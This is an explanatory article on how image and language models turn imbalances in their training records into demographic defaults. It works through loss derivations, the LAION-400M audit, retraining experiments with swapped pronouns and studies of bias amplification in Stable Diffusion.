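# How generative models turn past imbalances into defaults, and how to tell these from designers' rules

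## What is a default that nobody wrote?

A generative model is a program trained on a very large collection of images or text to produce new ones. People direct it with a prompt, a request in ordinary words. Most prompts specify very little of what the finished image or text will contain, and the model supplies the rest. Its default for a feature is what it produces when the prompt leaves that feature open, measured over many outputs. Models have defaults for furniture and weather as well as for people, but those for gender, race and age have drawn particular attention because they often follow old social inequalities.

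Suppose someone sends an image model the prompt "a portrait of a CEO" a hundred times, each time in a fresh session, and gets back a hundred white men. No single picture is odd, since many chief executives are white men and every portrait answers the request. The pattern appears only across repeated draws. *DefaultShift* (2026), an audit of sped-up image models, makes the same point about its own samples, each of which looks plausible alone.

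The hundred portraits, all of white men, would be very unlikely if the model drew white men much less than 97% of the time. At a rate of 97%, such a run would occur about once in 21 attempts, and at 90%, about once in 38,000. The portraits don't show why the rate is so high. The cause could be a written instruction to draw white men, an unbalanced set of training photographs, or a setting that an engineer chose to make pictures sharper. The portraits also don't show what the model would draw for "a photo of a manager", or what the next version of the product will draw. "White" and "man" are also the viewer's descriptions, since a drawn figure has no identity of its own. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) points out that studies of generated images can therefore only concern perceived gender. The same is true of race.

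### How a model fills in what the prompt leaves out

Many image generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. In training, the software adds random noise to a captioned picture, and a neural network uses the caption to help estimate what would undo the noise. The software compares the estimate with the right answer and slightly adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the next estimate closer. After training on enough pictures, the network can start from pure noise and a caption and remove the noise in steps until a new picture appears. Generating an output this way is called sampling. Each run starts from different noise, so one prompt can produce a hundred different faces.

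A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. To write, the model assigns probabilities in the same way, the software picks a token at random in proportion to them, and the process repeats with the longer text. After "The CEO took off", the candidates include "his" and "her", with probabilities that depend on the training texts. Language models and image generators have also begun to merge. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation built into the language model itself.

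Training gives the model a probability distribution, p(x | c), over every possible output x for a given prompt c. The default for a feature is the total probability of all the outputs that have it. For the CEO prompt, the default share of men is the sum of p(x | c) over every portrait x in which viewers would see a man. Nobody writes this sum into the model or can look it up, so researchers estimate it by sampling. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of image models, uses the term "default rate" for the share of images from a neutral prompt that show the stereotyped option.

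Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to reproduce a large body of data. It produces a base model. Post-training then shapes how the model responds, using instructions, ratings or written principles. Developers may keep several versions of one model. *Mage-Flow* (2026), from Microsoft, describes a base model, a post-trained version and a faster version that draws in four steps.

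A prompt is underspecified when it does not state the feature that someone is measuring. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, traced the difficulty to a mismatch between words and pictures. English does not require a writer to give anyone's gender, so "a boss addressing workers" is a complete description, but a realistic picture of the boss has to show a particular body. Hutchinson and colleagues argued that when the prompt gives no guidance, a model is likely to fall back on correlations in its training data. Longer prompts leave less for the model to fill in, but Ferreira (2024) observes in *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o* that no prompt describes an image pixel by pixel. Models fill in details of objects in the same way. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*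 (2025) gives the example of "a wedding cake" that always comes out tall, tiered and white.

Hutchinson and colleagues identified two ways to respect what the user left open. A system can keep the picture as vague as the words, with a stick figure or a person facing away, or it can return a varied set of pictures. A model can do neither in a single realistic portrait. Text can leave more unspecified, since an English story can refer to "the CEO" throughout without stating a gender. In Spanish, a writer or a model usually has to choose between *el director* and *la directora*.

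### Where a default can enter

Nine points lie between the raw data and the picture on the screen. *Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) documents most of them for one image model, including the wording of the model's instructions, which makes Lens a convenient example.

The team first collected data, combining public photographs and other real-world images, public synthetic images, private material such as posters and slides, and text set on random backgrounds. They chose these sources for variety of content, not for who is depicted, which depended on what others had photographed and published.

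Filtering then removes part of the collection. The Lens filters discard broken files, near-duplicates, and images that are small, sexual, watermarked, blurry, badly exposed, low in information or low in aesthetic score. People chose each threshold, and none refers to who is in the picture, although a filter for beauty or brightness could still discard one group more often than another. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes filters for personal information and harmful content, which also have purposes other than adjusting the mix of people.

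Captions connect pictures to words. For Lens, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 captioned all 800 million images, averaging about 109 words each. The team instructed the model to describe the main objects, their attributes, their relationships, perhaps their number, and the background. The instructions did not specify whether to mention a person's gender or race, so that depends on the captioning model's own defaults. If captions mention gender for women executives but not for men, the word "executive" on its own will be paired with pictures of men.

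In pretraining, people choose the network's design, its size and the length of training. They set no target for who should appear in the images, since the objective rewards matching the pictures and captions, whatever those contain. Lens uses a ready-made language model, GPT-OSS, to turn prompts into numbers, and the team left its weights unchanged. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) lists such text encoders as the first place where an association between "doctor" and men can enter an image system. An image model can therefore inherit an imbalance from text that its own developers never handled.

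Post-training lets developers set targets directly. Lens was post-trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model draws pictures, a second model scores them, and the software adjusts the weights towards whatever scored well. The team built 8,406 practice prompts from a list of categories that included race, gender and occupation, so it did make a choice about who is depicted, but only about which categories the prompts covered. The scoring model judged one picture at a time against criteria for that prompt, so it could not reward any particular mix of people across pictures. Text models go through comparable stages. Anthropic has trained its model Claude on chat transcripts, on documents about the constitution that sets out how Claude should behave, and with reinforcement learning. Developers can use any of these methods to change who appears in stories or pictures, or use them without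 considering who appears.

The finished model then goes into a product, where the operator can place a system prompt before each request. A person normally writes or approves this text, which users usually do not see. It may address who is depicted ("vary the people you show") or only tone and format.

Prompt rewriting alters the user's request before it reaches the image model. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) note in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* that users of commercial systems typically cannot switch this step off, and that the web versions do not display the revised text. Developers can use rewriting to change who appears, as OpenAI did by adding hidden words to DALL·E 2 prompts. The Lens rewriter is not meant to do this. Its general instructions are to preserve the user's scene and add reasonable visual details. No rule mentions gender,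 race or age, but the worked examples beneath the rules fill them in. "A woman standing on a street" becomes a young woman with long dark hair, and "A family portrait" becomes a father, a mother, a teenage daughter and a young son. The Lens team had another model, GPT-5.5, revise these instructions over repeated rounds, so possibly no person chose the members of that family.

Sampling settings control how the software draws from the distribution. By default, Lens removes noise in 20 steps, with a guidance value of 5. At each step, the software makes two estimates, one with the prompt (v₁) and one without it (v₀), and moves along v₀ + w(v₁ − v₀), where w is the guidance value. With w = 5, it goes five times as far in the direction that the prompt adds. For text, the corresponding setting is temperature, and a low temperature favours the most likely tokens. Developers choose these values for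 quality and fit to the prompt, not to control who is depicted.

The last step is an output filter. OpenAI's system card describes a monitor that checks each finished image and blocks any that violates policy. People write the policy, which covers content such as violence and sexual material. The filter changes the mix of people shown only if it blocks images of some groups more often than others, which Smith and colleagues call censorship bias.

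### Inherited patterns, rules and side effects

A default that nobody wrote is one that nobody chose as a default, even though people made decisions at every one of these points. Two kinds of default fit that description, and a third does not.

An inherited pattern comes from regularities in the training data, without anyone choosing it. For instance, most photographs with "CEO" in the caption show men, so the model draws men when asked for a CEO.

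A designer-written rule is an instruction, filter or training target that developers chose in order to produce a certain default. For instance, a developer might tell the prompt rewriter to add a randomly chosen gender to any prompt that names a job but no gender.

A side effect is a default caused by a choice the developer made for another purpose. For instance, a developer trains an image model to produce pictures that raters find attractive, and the model then draws younger people when asked for executives.

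These terms name causes, and several causes can act on the same portrait. In a hypothetical example, pretraining leaves a model that draws men in 75% of CEO portraits, and post-training for visual polish raises the share to 90%. The developer then has the rewriter insert "woman" into half of all such prompts, and the model follows the word every time. Users now see men in 45% of portraits, so a quick count would show little imbalance, even though the inherited pattern and the side effect both remain. Undoing the post-training for polish would lower the share of men by 15 points with the rewriter off (from 90% to 75%), but by only 7.5 points with it on (from 45% to 37.5%).

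The useful question about a given output is therefore how much each of the three contributes, and with which other parts of the system in place, rather than which one is the real cause. There are few answers, and *Position* (2026), a call for closer study of how training shapes models, argues that the field lacks studies measuring the connection between data and output across the whole training process. It also argues that each training stage could amplify, preserve or dampen a bias in the data.

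### Two different complaints

Criticism of defaults about people mixes two objections, which Ferreira separates. One is that a system shows a group in a demeaning way. Smith and colleagues cite a model that drew dark-skinned features for the prompt "a person stealing". The other is that a system treats a dominant group as the unstated norm, so that other people appear only when the user asks for them or when the setting makes them seem special. Linguists call a category that needs no mention "unmarked" and one that does "marked". In many workplaces a white man is the unmarked professional, while other people are marked with labels such as "woman engineer" or "Black judge".

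Only the second objection applies to the hundred CEOs. Every portrait may be flattering, and any harm falls on people who are absent. Counting who appears will detect an unstated norm like this one, but it can miss a demeaning portrayal, as in a set with equal numbers of men and women where the women are all assistants in the background.

Counting also requires a baseline, a distribution with which to compare the outputs. Ferreira sees a deeper difficulty here than a wrong number, because a generic scene often has no correct mix of people. Technology conferences in Silicon Valley and Nairobi draw different crowds, and a prompt for "a technology conference" specifies neither place, so choosing a baseline already involves a judgement about what the picture is supposed to represent.

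## How does an imbalance in past records become an expectation in a model?

Photographers and writers record only some of the people who hold a job, and developers gather only some of those records into a dataset. Training then turns frequencies in the dataset into probabilities, and a model's "expectation" consists only of these probabilities. The imbalance can change at every stage, so a default of 75% men for "a CEO" does not mean that 75% of chief executives are men, or ever were.

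### What the records hold

In a hypothetical country, 60 of every 100 chief executives are men. If the press publishes two captioned photographs of each man and one of each woman, there are 120 photographs of men for every 40 of women, so 75% show men. A collection from another country could also show 75% men if half of its photographs came from a decade when 90% of executives were men and half from a decade when 60% were. Unless the captions give dates, a model trained on either collection cannot distinguish the two histories.

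Real records are uneven in both ways. *The Gender Gap Tracker* uses software to identify people quoted by seven English-language Canadian news sites. Women made up less than 30% of the people quoted between October 2018 and September 2020. Part of that gap comes from who holds public office or runs companies, and part may come from whom reporters choose to call, but the articles alone don't show how much each contributes.

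*Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues, 2025) lists 593 popular novels from 1950 to 2019 and reports how many appear in Books3, a collection of about 200,000 books that developers have used to train language models. Books3 contains 59% of the listed novels from the 1950s and 92% of those from the 2000s. A model trained on Books3 therefore learns from most of the listed 1950s novels as well as from more recent ones.

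Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, measured how far pictures on the web depart from the workforce. In August 2020 they searched Google Images for 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor", "carpenter" and "neighbour", from accounts with no search history, and kept the top 100 pictures for each. They hired 6,392 online workers to classify the gender of the faces and took the majority judgment of three workers for each face. They then scored each category from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). For text, they used word embeddings built from more than 100 billion words of Google News. Embeddings represent words as points in a space, where words used in similar contexts lie close together, so the researchers could measure whether each category lay closer to words for men or to words for women.

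For the 2,986 categories with both measures, the average score was 0.14 in images, which corresponds to 57% men, and 0.03 in text. Images leaned towards men in 62% of categories and text in 56%. The text score can't be converted to a percentage of men, because the researchers rescaled it so that the most female and most male categories score −1 and 1. They report that other ways of rescaling gave the same result.

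Guilbeault and colleagues could match 685 of the occupations to official US employment figures for 2019. The average score was 0.08 in the workforce and 0.15 in Google Images, or roughly 54% and 57.5% men if each occupation counts equally. The average gap is modest, but associations were stronger in images than in text for both female-typed and male-typed categories. The images therefore exaggerated the contrast between men's and women's jobs, as well as showing more men overall. Google's ranking affected which pictures the researchers saw, but they found the same pattern in more than half a million images from Wikipedia and the film database IMDb.

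Records can also contain an imbalance that the workforce lacks. US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and working men. Yet *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that women looked younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. Among celebrities whose real ages could be calculated from published birth dates and dated photographs, women were on average 6.5 years younger than men on IMDb, 5.35 years younger in Google Images and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia. Viewers' misjudgements cannot explain those gaps, although the film industry's preference for young actresses might.

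Ordinary occupations are a better test, but the comparison is coarser because the census figures do not give age and gender together for single occupations. The researchers instead matched 867 occupations and compared whole industries. In sales, and in production and service work, women were older than men in every census year examined, but Google Images showed the men as older.

The same association appears in text. The team measured it in GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI language model from 2019. The more strongly a social category was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87 (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). Eight other language models gave similar results. In June 2024 the researchers also had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for named applicants in 54 occupations. Within the same occupations, résumés with women's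 names described people who were on average 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less relevant experience than those with men's names. OpenAI had already put that model through post-training, so the ChatGPT result cannot isolate the effect of old text, but the gap runs in the same direction as the one in the records.

Such pictures may also influence the people who produce the next set of records. In an experiment with 459 participants, some searched Google Images for pictures of occupations, uploaded what they found, and then estimated the average age of people in each occupation. Their estimates were 5.46 years lower after uploading a picture of a woman than after uploading a picture of a man for the same occupation.

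### From a frequency to a probability

Suppose a dataset contains 100 pictures captioned "CEO", 75 of men and 25 of women. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the model only has to predict whether a picture with that caption shows a man or a woman. Let q be the probability it assigns to a man.

Language models train on a measure called cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to whatever actually appeared. A picture of a man costs −ln q and a picture of a woman costs −ln(1 − q), so a confident prediction costs little when it is right and a great deal when it is wrong. The average cost over the 100 pictures is

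L(q) = −0.75 ln q − 0.25 ln(1 − q).

| Probability assigned to a man (q) | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.75 | 0.562 |
| 0.90 | 0.655 |
| 0.99 | 1.159 |
| 1.00 | infinite |

The slope of the loss is −0.75/q + 0.25/(1 − q). It equals zero when 0.25q = 0.75(1 − q), which gives q = 0.75, and the loss rises on either side. The loss is therefore lowest when q matches the frequency of men in the data. A model that assigned a man probability 1 would have an infinite loss, because it would assign probability 0 to 25 of the pictures.

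The same result follows from the individual adjustments. The network computes a score z and converts it to q with the formula q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a higher score means a higher probability of a man. Each picture of a man raises z by an amount proportional to 1 − q, and each picture of a woman lowers it by an amount proportional to q. At q = 0.5, the 75 pictures of men raise z by 37.5 units in total and the 25 pictures of women lower it by 12.5, so q rises. At q = 0.75, the pictures of men raise z by 75 × 0.25 = 18.75 units and the pictures of women lower it by 25 × 0.75 = 18.75, so z stops changing.

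No line of the code specifies that chief executives are men. The loss has no term for gender, nobody enters the figure of 75%, and the software never calculates it. Given 100 pictures of nurses, 10 of them men, the same code would settle at 10% men, and at 30% for glasses if 30 of the nurses wore them.

The same argument applies to real outputs, which have far more than two possibilities. Let p(x | c) be the frequency of output x in the data when the text is c, and q(x | c) the probability that the model assigns to it. The average loss for that text is −Σ p(x | c) ln q(x | c), summed over every possible x. This equals an amount that depends only on the data plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between p and q. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when q(x | c) = p(x | c) for every x, so the loss is lowest there. Adding up the probabilities of all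 outputs that have some feature shows that, at this optimum, the model's probability of the feature given the text equals the feature's frequency in the data given that text.

The relevant frequency is the share of men among pictures captioned "CEO", which may differ from their share among chief executives and in the whole dataset. A model trained on equal numbers of pictures of men and women can still produce 75% men for "CEO" if most of the women appear under other captions.

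Diffusion models use a different loss, the squared error of the network's noise estimates, but the best possible estimates also reproduce the imbalance. When a picture is almost pure noise, it could have started as any of the 100 training portraits. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is then the average of the correct estimates for all 100 portraits, 75 of which show men. As the model removes noise, the picture matches some portraits better than others, and the average shifts towards those. If every estimate is the best possible, the steps are small and the software applies no guidance, about 75% of runs end in a portrait of a man.

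No real model reaches the optimum exactly. Most captions occur only once, so a model that did would reproduce a single training picture for each of those, which nobody would want. A real model uses the same weights for every caption, so what it learns from "company president" or "boss" also changes its output for "CEO". This sharing lets the model respond to prompts that were not in its training data. It also means that a default reflects many related captions, whose influence cannot be worked out by simply counting them. Guidance, low temperatures and post-training can then move the outputs away from the frequencies in the data, often towards a larger imbalance.

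A model's dependence on its data is easy to see when it is trained on the records of a single period. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes talkie, a language model that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. When someone asked it about the year 2026, it described steamships connecting London and New York in ten days. Its developers also used the model to score nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events for surprise. This score is the same kind of quantity as the training loss, and it is higher when the model assigns a description a lower probability. The scores climbed sharply for events after 1930.

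Models learn prejudices from their training text in the same way they learn about steamships. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. Given the period phrase for "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model continued with a hostile stereotype of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. Given a neutral opening for a news report from Warsaw, the larger model produced a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group. These are single samples, and the first prompt already names its topic. They are consistent with models reproducing what often followed similar wording in their training text, since the hostile passage came after the kind of phrase that introduced such writing in print. *Wieszcz-XIX* treats such output as evidence that the model has learned its target distribution.

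Madhusudan and colleagues tested the effect of period more directly. They made seven versions of each of three existing language models, training each version further on novels from a different decade. They then asked the versions to complete sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is". Women's share of leadership roles was 8% after training on novels from the 1950s and 22% after training on novels from the 2010s. The direction of this change is more certain than its size, because the researchers collected only 50 responses per prompt. If each percentage comes from one model and one prompt, it represents 4 women for the 1950s and 11 for the 2010s.

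Later instructions do not easily replace what a model learned in pretraining. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, 2025) found that showing a modern model examples of period prose did not make it write in a consistent period style. After further training on such prose, its output fooled an automated judge but not human readers. Post-training can also introduce modern knowledge into a model trained on old text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained the model in *A Language Model from 1913* on 54 billion tokens of pre-1913 text, and had to restrict the answers used in post-training to vocabulary from historical documents to keep out later knowledge. The makers of talkie used a modern Claude model as a judge in post-training, and acknowledge that this introduced some anachronistic behaviour.

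### The LAION-400M audit

The derivation predicts that a model will default to men more often for words whose captions accompany more pictures of men. Checking this for image models requires knowing who appears in hundreds of millions of training pictures, and web captions often omit this information. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled all of LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. The collection distributes links instead of pictures, and the team recovered about 376 million pairs.

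A detection program drew 277 million boxes around people. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, in which gender was hard to recognise, and kept 199,931,986 boxes in 107.5 million images. Three models that handle both images and text then classified a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers selected 100,000 of these, mostly cases where all three models agreed, and used them to train a faster classifier for the whole dataset. It matched 97% of the labels set aside for testing. Two people then checked 648 pictures and found no confusion between men and women, but they found that the classifier sometimes inferred gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden, where a human would have chosen "unclear".

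About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. Girrbach and colleagues say this difference explains why models treat men as the default, but that explanation seems incomplete. Among boxes with one clear gender, only about 55% showed men, far below the share in many defaults for particular jobs. The derivation suggests that the relevant frequency is the one for each caption word, and the audit's other findings show how much that can vary. In pictures whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime, the share of men was 57% above its usual level, the share of people labelled Black was 51% above, and the share labelled Middle Eastern was about three times as high as usual.

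The researchers next tested whether the frequencies predict what models do. They combined the categories from Guilbeault and colleagues' study of online images with a second list, called So-B-IT, for a total of 3,710 words. For each word that appeared at least 100 times in the dataset, they took the captions that contained it and whose pictures showed only men or only women, then calculated the share of those pictures that showed women.

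They then measured the associations in two kinds of model. For CLIP, a family of models that score how well a picture matches a text, they compared each word's average match with pictures of women to its average match with pictures of men. They prompted versions 1.1 and 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with "A picture of a" followed by the word. They aimed for 100 usable pictures per word from each version, or 742,000 in total. A picture was usable only if it showed exactly one person whom a labelling model classified as male or female.

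For the main CLIP model, a linear fit on the women's share in the data explained 57%, 64% or 71% of the variation between words in the measured association, depending on which photographs of men and women the researchers used for the comparison. For the two versions of Stable Diffusion, it explained 64% and 63%.

These percentages are values of R², which compares two ways of guessing. The first guesses the overall average for every word. The second uses the best-fitting straight line. Then

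R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors from the line) / (sum of squared errors from the average).

An R² of 0.64 means that the line removes 64% of the squared error. The typical size of the errors falls by only 40%, because the square root of the remaining 0.36 is 0.6. The R² does not mean that old pictures cause 64% of the imbalance in any portrait, or that the line is right for 64% of words.

R² also doesn't measure how steep the line is. Suppose women appear in 30%, 50% and 70% of the training pictures captioned with three different jobs, and in 10%, 50% and 90% of the pictures a model draws for those jobs. The points lie exactly on a line, so R² is 1, even though the model has doubled every departure from an even split. A high R² therefore shows that a model ranks words much as its data do, but not whether the imbalances have grown.

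The audit shows only a correlation, because nobody changed the dataset to see whether the models changed with it. Other collections of web pictures and text probably contain similar associations, so the frequencies in LAION-400M partly stand in for those of the web in general. The evidence is less direct for Stable Diffusion than for the CLIP models, which were trained on LAION-400M itself. The two versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of a larger collection, LAION-5B, which the researchers expected to have a similar mix. They also use a text encoder that OpenAI trained on a separate, private dataset.

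Several things could explain the remaining 30 to 40%. Girrbach and colleagues point to indirect associations. If "CEO" often appears alongside "boardroom", and "boardroom" mostly accompanies pictures of men, that can strengthen the association between "CEO" and men. The shared weights described above would allow this. The relationship is also slightly curved, but fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only one to three percentage points. The training procedure may also enlarge some associations. Measurement error must account for some of the remainder, since a caption can contain a word that doesn't describe the person in the picture. The fit was worse for the So-B-IT list, which includes more adjectives and other general terms. Chance variation in the generated pictures probably matters little, because with 100 pictures per word the standard error of a percentage is at most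 five points, while the words range widely between mostly male and mostly female.

The same test for race was inconclusive, because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white. About 28% of the boxes showed people labelled White, and about 7% showed people labelled Black, the next largest group. More than half had no usable label. The race labels are also less certain than the gender labels. Two human annotators agreed only moderately with each other about race, and hardly more than they agreed with the classifier. The inconclusive result is therefore not evidence that racial defaults have a different origin.

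### Changing the data and training again

To show that the data cause a default, researchers have to change the data, hold everything else fixed and train again. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) made this practical for language models in *Pythia*. They released 16 models with up to 12 billion weights, saved copies from throughout training, and the exact order of the training text. Anyone could start from a saved copy and repeat the rest of the training with one change.

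Biderman and colleagues took four models, with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion weights, and repeated the last 7% of their training, or 21 billion tokens, with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-weight model, they also tried replacing the pronouns over the last 21%, or 63 billion tokens.

The researchers measured the effect with two tests. WinoBias uses sentences that mention two occupations. In their version, the model chose whether "him" or "her" could replace one of the occupations, and the score was the share of choices that fitted the stereotype, with 0.5 meaning no preference. CrowS-Pairs uses two versions of a sentence, one more stereotyped than the other, and measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped one.

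Models of every size made fewer stereotyped choices on WinoBias, with both amounts of altered data. The 6.9-billion model came to favour the pronoun that contradicted the stereotype. Scores on CrowS-Pairs also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which had been more biased. The models became only slightly worse at predicting text in general. Changing the last fourteenth of the training data was therefore enough to alter associations that the models had been learning from the start.

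However, the swap removed masculine pronouns from all of the remaining text, whatever the subject, and did not change any feminine pronouns to masculine ones. A model that simply came to prefer "her" everywhere would choose the stereotyped pronoun less often for mechanics and more often for nurses. Its score could move towards 0.5 even if it still distinguished the two jobs as it had before.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) used a more selective swap on newer models, the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. They picked WinoBias sentences that a model answered correctly when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and incorrectly when it did not. They then found the training documents that mentioned the occupations in those sentences and changed only the pronouns, from "he" to "she" for occupations held mostly by men and the reverse for those held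 mostly by women. They retrained the models over a short early stretch of pretraining, 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger, and repeated each run three times. They also repeated the original training without changes, because even identical runs gave slightly different results.

The gap in accuracy between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences narrowed for both models and both sets of occupations. Because the swap worked in both directions, a general drift towards feminine pronouns cannot explain the result. The 1-billion model started with the larger bias and showed the larger reduction. Nadkarni and colleagues define a causal effect as a measurable change in behaviour after a controlled change to the data. Under this definition, the altered feature need not be the only cause, and their results suggest that it was not.

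Their parallel experiment on facts shows how much a direct count can miss. A model might learn that Paris is the capital of France from documents that mention both names. When the researchers replaced all such documents in the latest stretch of training, accuracy on the affected facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. The learning disappeared only when they replaced every document that mentioned either name. Some of the association must therefore have come from documents that contained only one of the names, or from earlier training. If links between occupations and gender form the same way, that would account for part of the variation that direct counts left unexplained in LAION-400M.

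Both pronoun experiments altered part of a training run, whereas Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, trained small models from the beginning on a corpus of about 100 million words. Words for men made up 2.07% of the corpus and words for women 1.03%. The researchers added a copy of every sentence that contained a gendered term, with the gender reversed, so that the two appeared equally often. This enlarged the corpus by about 59%. Because the extra text could have changed the models by itself, they also trained a model on the original corpus plus the same number of randomly duplicated sentences. The balanced corpus clearly reduced bias, while the random duplicates reduced it only a little. The result held across four runs with different random starting points.

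Trhlik and colleagues also found that models with better scores on language tests tended to have higher bias scores, with a correlation of 0.83 across nine small models and 0.75 across 16 standard ones. Based on the derivation, this is plausibly because a model that fits its text more closely also fits the imbalances in it. The balance of gendered words was not the only factor, since removing toxic sentences from the corpus also reduced bias, and did so more than removing an equal number of other sentences.

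These small models fill in missing words instead of writing continuous text, and Trhlik and colleagues recommend confirming any finding on larger ones. All three retraining experiments also used language models and scored them on prepared sentences, which is quite different from counting the people in a hundred portraits. An equivalent experiment on images would train one generator on the original pictures and another on an altered set. Girrbach and colleagues note that even testing how the sampling of training data affects bias in CLIP would mean training the model from scratch.

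## Why are the outputs often more lopsided than the data?

Image models often enlarge an imbalance in their training data, although a model that reached the lowest possible training loss would only copy it. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found women in 15% of a sample of training pictures whose captions mentioned a CEO. Stable Diffusion 1.4, trained on the same collection, drew women in 1.8% to 11.9% of its pictures of CEOs, depending on the wording of the prompt. From the training sample to the generated pictures, women's share fell from 23% to almost zero for programmers and rose from 89% to 100% for nurses.

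When a model's outputs are more lopsided than its training data, researchers call the increase amplification. Part of the measured increase comes from comparing the outputs with the wrong training pictures. Other parts come from steps that sharpen the model's distribution, making likely outputs even more likely.

### What captions leave unsaid

Seshadri and colleagues studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, two image generators from 2022. For each of 62 occupations, they sampled 500 training pictures whose captions named the occupation. They then generated 500 pictures with each of four prompts. For engineers, these were "A photo of the face of an engineer", "A portrait photo of an engineer", "A photo of an engineer smiling" and "A photo of an engineer at work". A classifier labelled each person's perceived gender, and the researchers dropped pictures in which gender was unclear. On 200 pictures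 that people also labelled, the classifier matched the majority label 98% of the time.

For each occupation and prompt, the researchers calculated

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage of women in the training pictures. Each term measures the distance from an even split, so A is positive if the outputs are further from 50% than the data. For CEOs and the first prompt, A = |2.6 − 50| − |15 − 50| = 47.4 − 35 = 12.4 points.

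The formula ignores which gender is in the majority. Women appeared in 30.2% of the training pictures of writers and in 73.3% of the outputs for the first prompt. That gives an amplification of 3.5 points, even though the majority switched from men to women. Seshadri and colleagues left such cases out. Across the occupations where the majority stayed the same, the average amplification was 12.57 points for version 1.4 and 12.07 for version 1.5.

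They use engineers to show what is wrong with this comparison. Women appear in 25% of the training pictures and 10% of the outputs, so the model seems to have cut their share by more than half. But some captions indicate the person's gender with a word such as "woman", a pronoun or a first name. Women appear in 40% of the pictures with those captions and only 10% of the rest. The prompt "A photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't indicate gender either, so the fair comparison is with the pictures whose captions don't, and women make up 10% of both those pictures and the outputs. These round figures are illustrative. The detailed results list 20.6% women in the training pictures of engineers and between 0% and 10.6% in the outputs, depending on the prompt and the version.

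A model learns the frequency for each kind of text, not the average over all of them. If half of the captions reveal gender, and the frequency is 40% in one half and 10% in the other, the average is 25%, which is wrong for both halves.

People tend to mention gender in a caption when readers would not assume it. In the training data, 68% of captions for pictures of female mechanics stated the person's gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Women made up 17.6% of the mechanics overall, or 176 of every 1,000. If the same caption rates apply to that sample, gender is left out for about 56 of those 176 women and 577 of the 824 men. Women are therefore only about 9% of the mechanics whose captions don't give gender. Across all the occupations, captions were less likely to contain female words or names where women were more common in the pictures (correlation −0.46).

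Many of the pictures of women mechanics therefore shape what the model produces for "female mechanic" and have less influence on what it produces for "mechanic". Adding more pictures captioned this way might do little to change the default. The LAION-400M audit also counted captions that state gender, which may explain some of the variation that its straight-line fit did not.

Captions and prompts differ in more than their gender words. Training captions that contain "president" mention the president of a business association or of basketball operations at the Indiana Pacers, whereas the model usually draws a national leader when prompted with "president". Seshadri and colleagues therefore used a program that measures similarity between texts to find the 500 captions closest to each prompt. In a final test, they removed the difference by using the training captions themselves as prompts and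 generating 10 pictures for each. The results for version 1.4 were as follows.

| Training pictures in the comparison | Prompts | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All captions with the occupation | Four short prompts | 12.57 |
| Captions that don't reveal gender | Four short prompts | 8.66 |
| The 500 captions most similar to the prompt | Four short prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions that don't reveal gender | Four short prompts | 4.35 |
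| All captions with the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |
| Captions that don't reveal gender | The captions themselves | 2.05 |

The 0.68 figure makes the model look more faithful than it is. On average, about 60% of the captions for an occupation revealed gender, and the model drew the stated gender 98% of the time when they did, so these prompts left almost no room for amplification. The 2.05 figure is more informative, although the captions behind it can still contain clues to gender, such as clothing or a beard.

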